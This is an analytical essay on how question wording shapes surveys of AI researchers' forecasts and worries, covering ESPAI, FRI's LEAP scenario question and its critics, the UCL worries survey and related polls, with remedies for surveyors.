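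| AI at the end of 2030 | Her probability | Share of the panel choosing "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Well short of the slow scenario | 10% | 90% |
| About as the slow scenario describes | 10% | 70% |
| About as the moderate scenario describes | 60% | 20% |
| About as the rapid scenario describes | 20% | 0% |

She gives the slow scenario a 10% chance of coming true roughly as written. She gives it a 20% chance of being the best match, because it would also be the closest scenario if AI fell well short of it. To forecast the share of people who will vote "slow", she multiplies the share she expects in each world by that world's probability and adds the results: 9 + 7 + 12 + 0 = 28%. Of those 28 points, 12 come from the moderate world, where she thinks the people voting "slow" would be wrong.

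Even her best forecast of the vote depends on how FRI scores it. FRI uses squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, so her best answer is the average share, 28%. If FRI used absolute error, it would be the median share, 20%. The question's wording doesn't make clear whether to give the average share or the most likely one.

### Why FRI asked about the panel

People will have to judge which scenario best matches 2030, because AI may by then be far ahead of the slow scenario in some fields and behind it in others. Someone who cares most about science could choose "rapid" while someone who cares most about robots chooses "slow".

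The panel's vote produces a definite number, which FRI can compare with each forecast and use to award prizes. Murphy and colleagues want the prizes to encourage people to report what they really expect. The method has precedents in forecasting research, where settling a question by a group's judgment is called intersubjective resolution.

The method works well when the members of a group are sure to agree. Suppose someone gives a volcano a 51% chance of erupting by 2050. Every volcanologist will know whether it erupted, so the share who say it did will be either 0% or 100%. The average of those two, weighted by their probabilities, is 51%, so the forecast of the vote equals the probability of the event. LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize problems is closer to this case because a proof either exists or doesn't, though people could still argue about how much AI had helped. The median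 expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030.

The scenario question is different because people will probably disagree about which scenario matches best, whatever happens. A forecaster also has to guess which experts will still be voting, since the number who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

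### The criticisms

The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, by Yarrow Bouchard, appeared within days of the report in November 2025. Bouchard considers even the slow scenario "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", and originally objected that respondents could not choose less progress than that. Calling so much progress "slow" could suggest to respondents that it is the least anyone should expect, and so lead them to predict faster progress.

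An FRI researcher who worked on the report replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that the panelists could understand this. Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long question. Some respondents had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The reply shows that someone who expects stagnation has a scenario to choose, but it doesn't show that reading the descriptions leaves people's expectations unchanged. Bouchard's evidence that the slow scenario is too ambitious is also weak. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032, but the slow scenario requires much less. Its robots are slower than most people and need occasional guidance.

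Another LEAP question used a scale with a lower minimum. It asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Experts gave a 16% chance that AI would matter no more than a "technology of the year" such as the VCR, so they were evidently willing to consider a small effect when the scale included one. But a very capable technology can have little effect if few people use it, so we can't infer how they would have answered a scenario question whose lowest option was stagnation.

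Bouchard then objected that FRI's announcement of the results had dropped the qualifier "best matching", which FRI soon agreed to restore. Bouchard's larger objection was that a forecast share of votes isn't a probability. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%. The FRI researcher at first defended presenting the shares as probabilities, arguing that the panel's judgment settles the question.

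The pseudonymous forum writer titotal took up this objection in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (December 2025), after discussing it with FRI. The post distinguishes the chance of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it. The survey asked for the share, but a footnote in the report described the result as the chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice, and the main text presented it as the chance of rapid progress.

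If the report mixed these up, respondents probably did too. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what it had asked. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, has said that he misread it. The instructions may have added to the confusion, because they also asked respondents to select the scenario that "you feel best represents your views", even though the question was about other people's votes.

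### What FRI changed and what it defended

By December 2, 2025, FRI had corrected the report and the announcement. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the new wording for both the 23% and the 28% in a blog post that month.

FRI still defended the question. Karger gave titotal the example of Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own view is of little use, but his forecast of what his peers will say can still be informative, and FRI can reward him for getting it right. titotal replied that one number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress has a 50% chance and the panel will recognize it if it happens, or may think the panelists will choose at random.

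The published 23% shows how much this matters. Suppose all the experts answered the question as written, and expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. If p is their average probability of rapid progress, the average answer is

0.9 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.23

which gives a p of about 4%. If they expected only 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, p is about 16%. If they expected a unanimous and correct vote, or misread the question and gave their own probability, it is 23%. The survey contains nothing that would tell these cases apart.

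Karger also argued that the error does not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. This seems right for the finding that experts expect slower progress than AI company leaders do. In each case above, the experts' probability of rapid progress is 23% or lower, so correcting for the panel's mistakes would widen the gap with the company leaders. But titotal has a point that people often quote single findings from long reports, and that few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general.

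As a remedy, titotal suggested asking people directly for the chance of each scenario, even though nobody can score the answer. Respondents would also estimate the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will agree with them if progress turns out to be rapid. FRI could score these two kinds of estimates, which would show how much each person trusts the panel.

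### Later questions and the missing tests

FRI and its collaborators have since changed the question. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and others how likely each scenario was to be an expert panel's most common choice. The respondent in the example would answer 20% for slow progress, since "slow" wins the vote only in the first two worlds. Her answer is a probability, and if she trusts the panel's majority to be right, it equals her probability that slow progress fits best.

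The paper still describes the answers more simply, as each person's "subjective probability" of ending up in a given scenario. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% probability, which leaves about 39% for slow progress. LEAP's experts gave slow progress 28%. The change of wording may have contributed to the difference, but the two surveys also had different respondents and took place at different times.

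In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it would. Their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

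A heading in the same post shortens this to a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which leaves out both the panel's agreement and the assumption that AGI will come. Given an 80% chance that AGI ever comes, the overall chance reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The panel's figures put that point around 2057, about seven years later than the heading suggests. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

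FRI does not appear to have published the results of its framing tests by early December 2026. Its panel is large enough to test the scenario question. For example, 150 experts could answer the original version while 150 others gave their own probability of each scenario. If answers varied as much as in 2025, chance alone would make the two groups' averages for rapid progress differ by more than 3 or 4 points only 1 time in 20. A true average of 4%, or even 16%, would therefore be easy to distinguish from 23%. If the two versions produced the same average, most people had probably been giving their own probability all along.

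## Asking how likely a catastrophe is or what researchers worry about

ESPAI respondents had to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and most gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers what worries them most, and only about 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible because the same person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

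### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020. The survey ran for a month in June and July 2024, offered respondents no payment, and produced 4,260 responses for analysis. One open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received 3,718 written responses.

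The team then had to turn these texts into percentages. Software for finding topics proved unhelpful, so one researcher read a tenth of the answers and sorted them into 65 categories. After discussion the team settled on 51, and assigned each answer to up to three of them. The table shows the four largest categories and those closest to the subject of ESPAI's extinction questions:

| Category | Share of answers |
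|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified fears) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The reported 3% is rounded from the 3.4% of respondents, about 126 people, whose answers were categorized as existential risk. The category shares add up to about 137%, so many answers fell into more than one category. A person who wrote about fake news and then mentioned extinction could count toward both, so some of the 126 may not have put existential risk first.

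The boundaries of the category matter more. ESPAI's extinction questions include severe disempowerment, but the UCL team counted disempowerment separately, along with fears about controlling AI. The last five categories in the table add up to 12%. The true share is lower if some answers were counted in more than one, and not all the answers concern a catastrophe. One in the "advanced AI" category reads "I think the most interesting one is AGI." Still, 3.4% probably understates the share of researchers whose main worry was an AI system that people cannot control.

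Karanam, who did most of the sorting, makes a similar point in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writing that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that a larger group than the 3% worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Yet the article's subtitle is "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that answer, because it asked for a single greatest worry, and people can be concerned about other things too.

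### How 5% and 3% can both be right

Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and is almost certain that fake videos will distort the next election in her country. If a survey asks for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, she writes 5%. If it asks what worries her most, she writes "fake news", which is consistent with her first answer because she expects that harm soon and has little doubt about it.

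Two other invented respondents show that the questions can also come apart in other ways:

| Chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | Main worry | Among those who say 5% or more? | Among the 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fake news | Yes | No |
| 1% | Human extinction | No | Yes |
| 20% | Terrorists with AI | Yes | No |

The second person thinks extinction is very unlikely but far worse than anything else that could happen. The third expects terrorists to use AI to design a plague that could end civilization. ESPAI's basic question covers that outcome, but if he mentions only the terrorists, the UCL team would probably classify his answer as malicious use.

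The percentages are compatible. In ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. If the UCL respondents had the same views, and everyone who named existential risk as their main worry belonged to that 58%, then about 1 in 17 people in that group named it. The two surveys also had different respondents. In ESPAI, 15% of the authors reached at six leading venues responded, while the UCL analysis covers about 4% of a much broader group.

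One in 17 is still a low share for a danger of this size. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and we might expect someone who took that number seriously to worry about it more than about fake news. Perhaps most people care more about what is close and likely than about expected deaths. Or perhaps respondents often write "5%" to mean "unlikely", which would support critics who doubt that the percentages reflect considered beliefs. To find out, a surveyor would have to ask the same people both questions, then ask those who gave 5% or more but named a different worry why they chose it.

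### The objection to probability questions

More broadly, O’Donovan and colleagues argue that by asking researchers for forecasts, ESPAI treats them as if they had special access to the future. Research on other technologies suggests that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed. The team thinks a single probability hides that uncertainty and leaves no room for respondents to think about risk in other ways. They add that the organization behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk.

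A single percentage doesn't show how much thought went into it. A researcher who has spent months on the question and one who has spent ten seconds can both write 5%, and the published result counts them equally. But ESPAI does show disagreement between researchers, because it publishes the full range of answers. It also shows mixed feelings, since 64% of respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Bao and colleagues reached a similar result without asking for probabilities. In their survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which the UCL paper praises as more robust, they classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning that these scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

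The two teams' views on the reliability of forecasts are closer than the criticism suggests. Grace and colleagues also warn against treating researchers' predictions as a reliable guide, and they cite the wording effects in their own survey as evidence against the answers' accuracy. They still consider the predictions useful as one piece of evidence among several. O'Donovan and colleagues would rather study how researchers understand the technology and its problems.

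Answers to the open question also leave out how worried a researcher is. Someone who can't sleep because of AI and someone who is mildly uneasy may both write "jobs". Neither answer shows which worry would have come second, or how close it was, so a respondent with a long list of serious worries looks the same as one with a single small worry.

The format also affects which worries come up. In the same UCL survey, researchers could tick items on a list of ways AI "could have a negative impact on people's lives", and the use of data without consent was among the three they chose most often. When they described their greatest worry in their own words, 4% mentioned privacy and about 1% mentioned training data. Many evidently recognize the problem on a list but don't name it as their greatest worry.

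The team also goes too far when it infers, from the worries researchers named, that they tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. In another part of the survey, 51% agreed that AGI, which the survey left undefined, is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. Existential risk and alignment came up at a rate of only about 5% among those who agreed, compared with 1% among those who disagreed. Most people who expect AGI named something else as their main worry, so naming misinformation or jobs is weak evidence of whether someone expects very powerful AI.

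### Rating how much concern a scenario deserves

ESPAI has its own questions about concern, which let respondents be worried about several things at once. In 2023, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The options were no concern, a little, substantial and extreme. Grace and colleagues report these shares for substantial and extreme concern combined:

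| Scenario | Substantial or extreme |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |

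In ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 9% of the UCL respondents named misinformation as their greatest worry. The UCL question asked only about the greatest worry, so the 9% doesn't mean that the other respondents are unconcerned about misinformation. The same goes for existential risk. More than 30% of ESPAI respondents thought the closest scenario, "A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe", deserved substantial or extreme concern, about nine times the share who named existential risk in the UCL survey.

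The two surveys' results are more similar on the order of the worries. When ESPAI's scenarios are ranked by extreme concern, false information comes first and the AI system with the wrong goals comes seventh. UCL's finding that researchers worry more about misinformation than about existential risk therefore holds even when they aren't asked for a single worry, but the claim that few of them are concerned about existential risk depends on asking for only one.

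Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and concern ratings can't separate these reasons. A researcher who thinks engineered viruses are a 1% risk that could kill a billion people might choose "extreme", as might a colleague who considers small attacks almost certain but expects few deaths. They would recommend very different precautions. The word "deserve" adds another possible reason, since someone could choose "extreme" because others are ignoring the problem.

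If people weigh both likelihood and severity, making a scenario worse could lower its rating by making it seem less likely. Answers to questions about work weakly suggest this effect. In ESPAI, 47% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless. Grace and colleagues compare this with polls in which 50% of the public were concerned about AI replacing jobs and 68% about mass unemployment. They suggest that respondents found more extreme scenarios less likely. That may explain why ESPAI's figure is the lowest, but not why the harsher phrase "mass unemployment" drew more concern in the polls. The surveys also had different respondents and answer options, so wording may not be the main cause of the differences.

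Researchers may also call a problem important without giving it priority. ESPAI respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system will carry out a request literally, even when the person wouldn't want the result. More than half called this a very important problem (41%) or one of the most important in the field (13%). But respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Asking only about importance would have made the problem look more urgent to researchers than it was.

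### Agreeing or disagreeing with a statement

Some surveys ask researchers to agree or disagree with a statement instead of giving a probability or rating. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. One statement, quoted by Grace and colleagues, called it "plausible" that "decisions made by AI" or by machine-learning systems could lead, within this century, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

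The result depends on how respondents interpret "plausible." Two researchers who both put the risk at 2% may answer differently, because one thinks that is too high to ignore and the other thinks it is too unlikely to count. A researcher whose estimate rises from 1% to 4% may disagree with the statement both times. So the result doesn't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was, or even whether those who agreed thought it more likely than those who disagreed did.

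The nearest ESPAI result is for the question with a 100-year limit, on which 41% of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of 10% or more. The similarity of 36% and 41% may be a coincidence, so it doesn't establish that "plausible" means about 10%. The two surveys had different respondents, and their questions covered different outcomes and causes. A nuclear war need not end humanity or permanently disempower it, so more people should accept the statement than would give extinction the same probability. But "decisions made by AI" seems to leave out a terrorist who uses AI to design a weapon, which ESPAI's question includes, and this should reduce agreement with the statement.

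A statement about what researchers *should* do can get much broader agreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", 78% agreed or strongly agreed (77% in the detailed results). For "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", 43% agreed.

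Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. They can do so consistently, because a person may think that newspapers exaggerate the danger and also that engineers should take it seriously. Whether respondents call the risk "overstated" depends partly on what they have heard other people say about it. Agreeing with the statement about researchers requires only some concern, of any degree and about any catastrophe.

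ESPAI shows a similar combination. In 2023, 55% of the 671 people who were asked said people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet most of the survey's respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A newspaper could truthfully report either that most AI researchers think the public's fears come largely from misunderstandings or that most see a real chance of disaster.

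Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say, cannot explain most of the 77% in Field's survey who agreed that researchers should be concerned. The survey also included statements that argue against concern, and only 17% agreed that "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". People who agree with everything would be among that 17%, so they can make up at most 17% of the sample. At least 60% of the respondents must have had some other reason to agree that researchers should be concerned.

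The share of AI safety researchers in the sample has little effect on this result. They were about 9% of the respondents, and many came from a fellowship program in which Field took part. Even if all of them agreed, about three quarters of the other respondents must have agreed too. But Field notes that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and separating respondents by profession can't fully correct for that.

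Field also tested whether reading a passage changes people's answers. Respondents answered the same statements twice and, in between, read one of four passages assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Answers moved slightly toward more concern, but the results were too weak to show that the reading caused the change. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

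### Asking how fast AI should develop

Questions about the pace of AI seem closer to a policy choice, but they depend just as much on their wording. In 2023, ESPAI respondents chose which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The answers were spread widely:

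| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The first three rows add up to 62% of respondents, who wanted progress to stay at its current speed or slow down. The last three add up to 66%, who wanted it to stay at its current speed or speed up. The totals overlap because both include respondents who preferred the current speed. Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%).

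The instruction about all projects probably made slower progress more attractive. A researcher who fears that a slowdown in one country would let another take the lead can choose "somewhat slower" here, because everyone would slow down together. The same person might vote against a law that slowed only their own country's projects. The question also doesn't specify a method of slowing down, so the answers can't show whether respondents would accept the drawbacks of enforcing a limit.

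Field instead asked, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" The four options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and developing "more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible". No option represented the current pace. The last one also left out the word AGI, so respondents who wanted better AI quickly but preferred to stop short of AGI had no clear option to choose. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while the full sample showed little agreement.

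Respondents to the UCL survey rated the statement "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Disagreeing with it doesn't mean wanting a slowdown, since someone who likes the current pace would disagree, and so might someone who wants somewhat faster progress with time for testing. A forced choice can mislead in a similar way. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. Respondents had to choose one, but a researcher who believes that AGI itself would have an acceptable balance could want both.

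More recent figures come from the general public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls taken in 2026, each with a different question. The share of US adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Differences between the pollsters' samples and dates may explain some of that range. All five figures are well above the 35% of researchers who preferred slower progress in 2023, but they don't show how researchers would answer now.

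In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down, which a person can want while preferring the current speed for now. The signatures also don't show how many of their colleagues read the statement and disagreed.

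## When wording matters and what surveyors can do about it

Some changes of wording moved the answers by a factor of hundreds of thousands, while others made no measurable difference. The comparisons behind these results also vary a lot in quality:

| What changed | Who answered | Result | Random assignment? | Same event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a year or for a probability | AI researchers | 17 or 34 years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Yes | Yes |
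| Every task or every occupation | AI researchers | 2047 or 2116 | Yes | Disputed |
| All AI causes or loss of control only | AI researchers | Mean risk of 16.2% or 19.4% | Yes | No |
| No time limit or 100 years | AI researchers | Mean risk of 16.2% or 14.4% | Yes | No |
| One blank or five outcomes adding up to 100% | AI researchers | Mean risk of 16.2% or 9% | No, mostly the same people answered both | Nearly |
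| Percentages, or odds after examples | College graduates | 5% or 1 in 15 million | No, the same group answered twice | Yes |
| A scenario's probability or its share of a panel's votes | AI experts | Unknown | No, all got the question about votes | No |
| Probability of catastrophe or greatest worry | Two separate samples of AI researchers | 58% gave at least 5%, 3% named existential risk | No | No |
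| Four or five examples of AI safety research | AI researchers | No detectable difference | Yes | Yes |

The two most striking results, for odds and for greatest worries, come from comparisons without random assignment. Where software assigned the versions at random, the effects range from nothing to a fourfold difference in the time until full automation, and the fourfold difference comes from several changes made at once. Whether the question asked for a year or a probability was the only randomly assigned difference that changed the answers while clearly leaving the event the same. One format gave times until HLMI twice as long as the other, so a factor of two is the best-supported figure for how much wording alone can change these researchers' forecasts.

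The answer scale also limits how far an answer can move. Years and odds have no upper limit, so a respondent who is unsure can easily be off by a factor of ten. On a five-option scale from "much less" to "much more", an answer can shift by at most four steps.

The effect is just as visible for an ordinary job as for HLMI, so people's unfamiliarity with the idea of machines that can do everything is not enough to explain it. Adamczewski looked at the raw forecasts for retail salespeople. When the question fixed the year at 2043, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by then. When the question instead fixed the probability at 50%, only about 15% of researchers named 2043 or later.

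The table can't show how often wording matters, because surveyors and their critics mostly write about the cases where it did. A rewording that changes nothing rarely gets more than a line in an appendix.

### A change that made no difference

The clearest null result in the 2023 ESPAI comes from a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Everyone saw four examples of such research: making algorithms easier for people to interpret, long-term existential risks, formal verification of AI systems, and policy. A random half also saw a fifth, on finding and reducing bias in AI models.

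Grace and colleagues compared the average answers of the two groups, 1,329 people in all, and found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.56). With that many people, a true effect larger than about a seventh of a standard deviation is unlikely.

Adding bias as a fifth example could have made researchers who care about discrimination but dismiss talk of extinction keener on safety research. Perhaps it did, but also made colleagues who don't think of bias as a safety problem less keen. A comparison of averages can't detect changes that cancel out. A simpler explanation is that most respondents answered from a general attitude toward safety research, and one more example did little to change it. Across both versions, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

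The three versions of the extinction question also produced similar medians. Grace and colleagues say they varied the wording partly to learn how much difference it makes, but these versions are less useful for that because they also ask about different events. If a narrower question gets a similar answer, the wording could have no effect, or its effect could be hiding a real difference in what people expect.

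AI Impacts also tried different logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations, including the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Every combination had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. Katja Grace warns that this wasn't a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. The response rates also don't show whether the logos affected people's answers.

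The same appendices show that researchers' dates depended far more on the question asked than on the conferences they were recruited from. People who had published at the two original conferences and people recruited from the four newer venues gave 50% dates for HLMI only about three months apart. For FAOL, the difference was about six years.

### Do researchers have opinions to measure?

These results could mean that respondents make up their answers on the spot, in which case no average of those answers can be trusted. Or AI researchers may hold rough views, so that rewording a question changes the exact number they give but not the general direction. Survey researchers have debated these two possibilities since the 1960s.

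In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same American voters had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin flips. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1960 answers should have been harder to predict. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and that most of the others answered almost at random. Critics such as Christopher Achen replied that vague questions can make people with real opinions look just as unstable.

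Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about a farm-trade bill that hardly anyone had heard of (*Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, 1981). About three in ten gave an opinion, but only about one in ten did when the question offered "no opinion" as an option. People who made up an opinion seemed to guess from the bill's name what it would do and then judge that, so their answers weren't random.

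An AI researcher who has never thought about HLMI may answer by turning a general feeling about technology into a date. Thousands of such answers can still produce an average that barely changes from one conference to another. So agreement between groups doesn't show that anyone had an opinion before the survey, because the same question may prompt the same guesses in every group.

There is better evidence that respondents hold rough views. On all four questions about extinction or comparable outcomes, a majority gave at least a 5% chance. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than those who had studied in North America, which would be odd if the answers were pure noise. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier.

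But the direction of change can also depend on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later. Forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey also moved later. A newspaper in 2022 could have reported that researchers had become slightly more optimistic about AI progress or much less optimistic, depending on which question it cited.

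In the 1980s, Schuman and the psychologist Jon Krosnick found that wording effects were generally no larger among people with weak opinions than among people with strong ones, so a large effect does not by itself show that people had no firm opinion. The public ESPAI data would allow a similar test. If the gap between the two timing versions shrank sharply among respondents who had thought a lot about HLMI, that would suggest the others were improvising. If the gap stayed the same, even well-considered opinions would seem to depend on how the question is worded.

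For now, broad statements look safer than exact ones. Most of the researchers surveyed see more than a negligible risk across the wordings ESPAI has tried, but the 2047 date depends on the wording. A reader's comment under *survey advice*, Grace's post on lessons from running surveys, describes how this could happen: the answer will lie somewhere between the extremes, but exactly where is arbitrary and will probably shift with the question.

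Researchers' answers can point in the same direction after a question is reworded and still be wrong, since they may reflect a shared mood rather than knowledge. Grace and colleagues count the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that even rough guesses can refute the common assumption that nobody who works on AI worries about existential risk. She recommends responding to the forecasts with more careful analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers.

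### Testing questions and keeping them the same

Surveyors can catch some problems before the survey goes out by asking test respondents to explain what each question seems to mean and talk through how they would answer it. ESPAI's organizers tested their questions this way with AI researchers and students. The post *lessons learned running the survey on ai existential risk* describes about ten such walkthroughs before a survey of prominent researchers in AI safety and governance.

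This method is good at finding misreadings. A few walkthroughs might have revealed that some LEAP panelists were giving their own probability of rapid progress instead of forecasting votes. But a few interviews will miss some problems. ESPAI asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if funding, or some other input, had been halved. Far more people than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

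A framing effect can also occur without any misunderstanding. Someone can explain both timing questions correctly and still give inconsistent answers to them. If each test respondent sees only one version, interviewers can't detect the inconsistency.

Keeping the wording constant also helps surveyors tell a change of opinion from a change of question. In 1940, 46% of Americans asked whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy said it should not, but only 25% of those asked whether it should "allow" them said it should. When Schuman and Presser repeated both versions in the 1970s, the gap was still large, but support for free speech had risen on both. Either wording showed the trend, though neither could establish how many Americans supported free speech.

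ESPAI has kept nearly all of its questions the same since 2016, which has also preserved their flaws, such as the mistaken 40-year option for HLMI. The same wording can still change in meaning between editions. Adamczewski points out that "within 10 years" meant by 2026 in the 2016 survey and by 2033 in the 2023 survey.

Schuman and Presser's farm bill question suggests another remedy, a visible "no opinion" box. ESPAI lets people skip nearly every question, but its extinction questions just ask for a number, and almost everyone gives one. Offering the box to a random half of respondents would show how many prefer not to guess. The box would also lose some information, because people with a rough but real opinion may tick it to save effort.

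### Why averaging does not remove the bias

Surveyors can randomly assign respondents different versions of a question, as ESPAI has done since 2016. This measures the wording effect but does not remove it. When two versions produce answers of 17 and 34 years, the surveyor still does not know which is closer to what researchers would say after careful thought. ESPAI's organizers then average the two.

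Averaging many people's answers often reduces error. If 100 people make independent errors, the error of their average is typically a tenth as large as one person's. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields. But a question's wording pushes many people in the same direction, so surveying ten times as many would make the average more precise without reducing the bias.

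Averaging over versions cancels the bias only by luck. Suppose that, after careful thought, researchers would put the 50% date for HLMI 40 years away. The answer of 17 years is then 23 years too early, the answer of 34 is 6 years too early, and their midpoint of 25.5 is 14.5 years too early. If one version is off by *a* years and the other by *b*, the midpoint is off by

(*a* + *b*) / 2

which is zero only when the two errors are equal and opposite. (ESPAI averages probabilities instead of dates, but the same problem applies.)

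The midpoint can't be further off than the worse of the two versions. If the considered answer lies between 17 and 34 years, the midpoint misses it by at most 8.5 years. This makes it a sensible hedge for someone who has no idea which version is better, but anyone with a good reason to prefer one version should give it more weight.

The surveyor also has to choose which kind of average to use. Adamczewski compares the ordinary mean with the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, and so gives very small probabilities much more influence. For 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds about 1%. The difference would be much larger for the college graduates' two estimates of extinction from any cause, 5% and 1 in 15 million, which have an ordinary mean of 2.5% and a geometric mean of odds of about 1 in 17,000.

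Reporting a range avoids some of this false precision. Grace and colleagues do this for risk in their abstract, reporting that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, "depending on how we asked". The abstract gives separate dates for HLMI and FAOL, but each date combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. It could also show how wording affects timelines by adding one line, such as "17 or 34 years, depending on the form of the question".

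Adamczewski's preferred chart, which pools the task and occupation answers, shows the middle half of individual forecasts. A band containing 95% of them would cover almost the whole chart. Readers can see from such a band that they shouldn't rely on a single year, but they would need separate bands for each version of the question to see how much of the spread comes from the wording. Any range also leaves out the answers to questions that nobody has tried.

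### Asking one person both questions

A surveyor could also show the same person both versions of the question and ask her to reconcile her answers. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and later gives it a 20% chance within 20 years. The surveyor could use software to point out that her first answer implies at least a 50% chance within 20 years, and to ask which number she wants to change and why.

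None of the surveys described so far has done this with AI researchers. Most ESPAI respondents answer two questions about extinction or similar outcomes, but they aren't asked to compare their answers.

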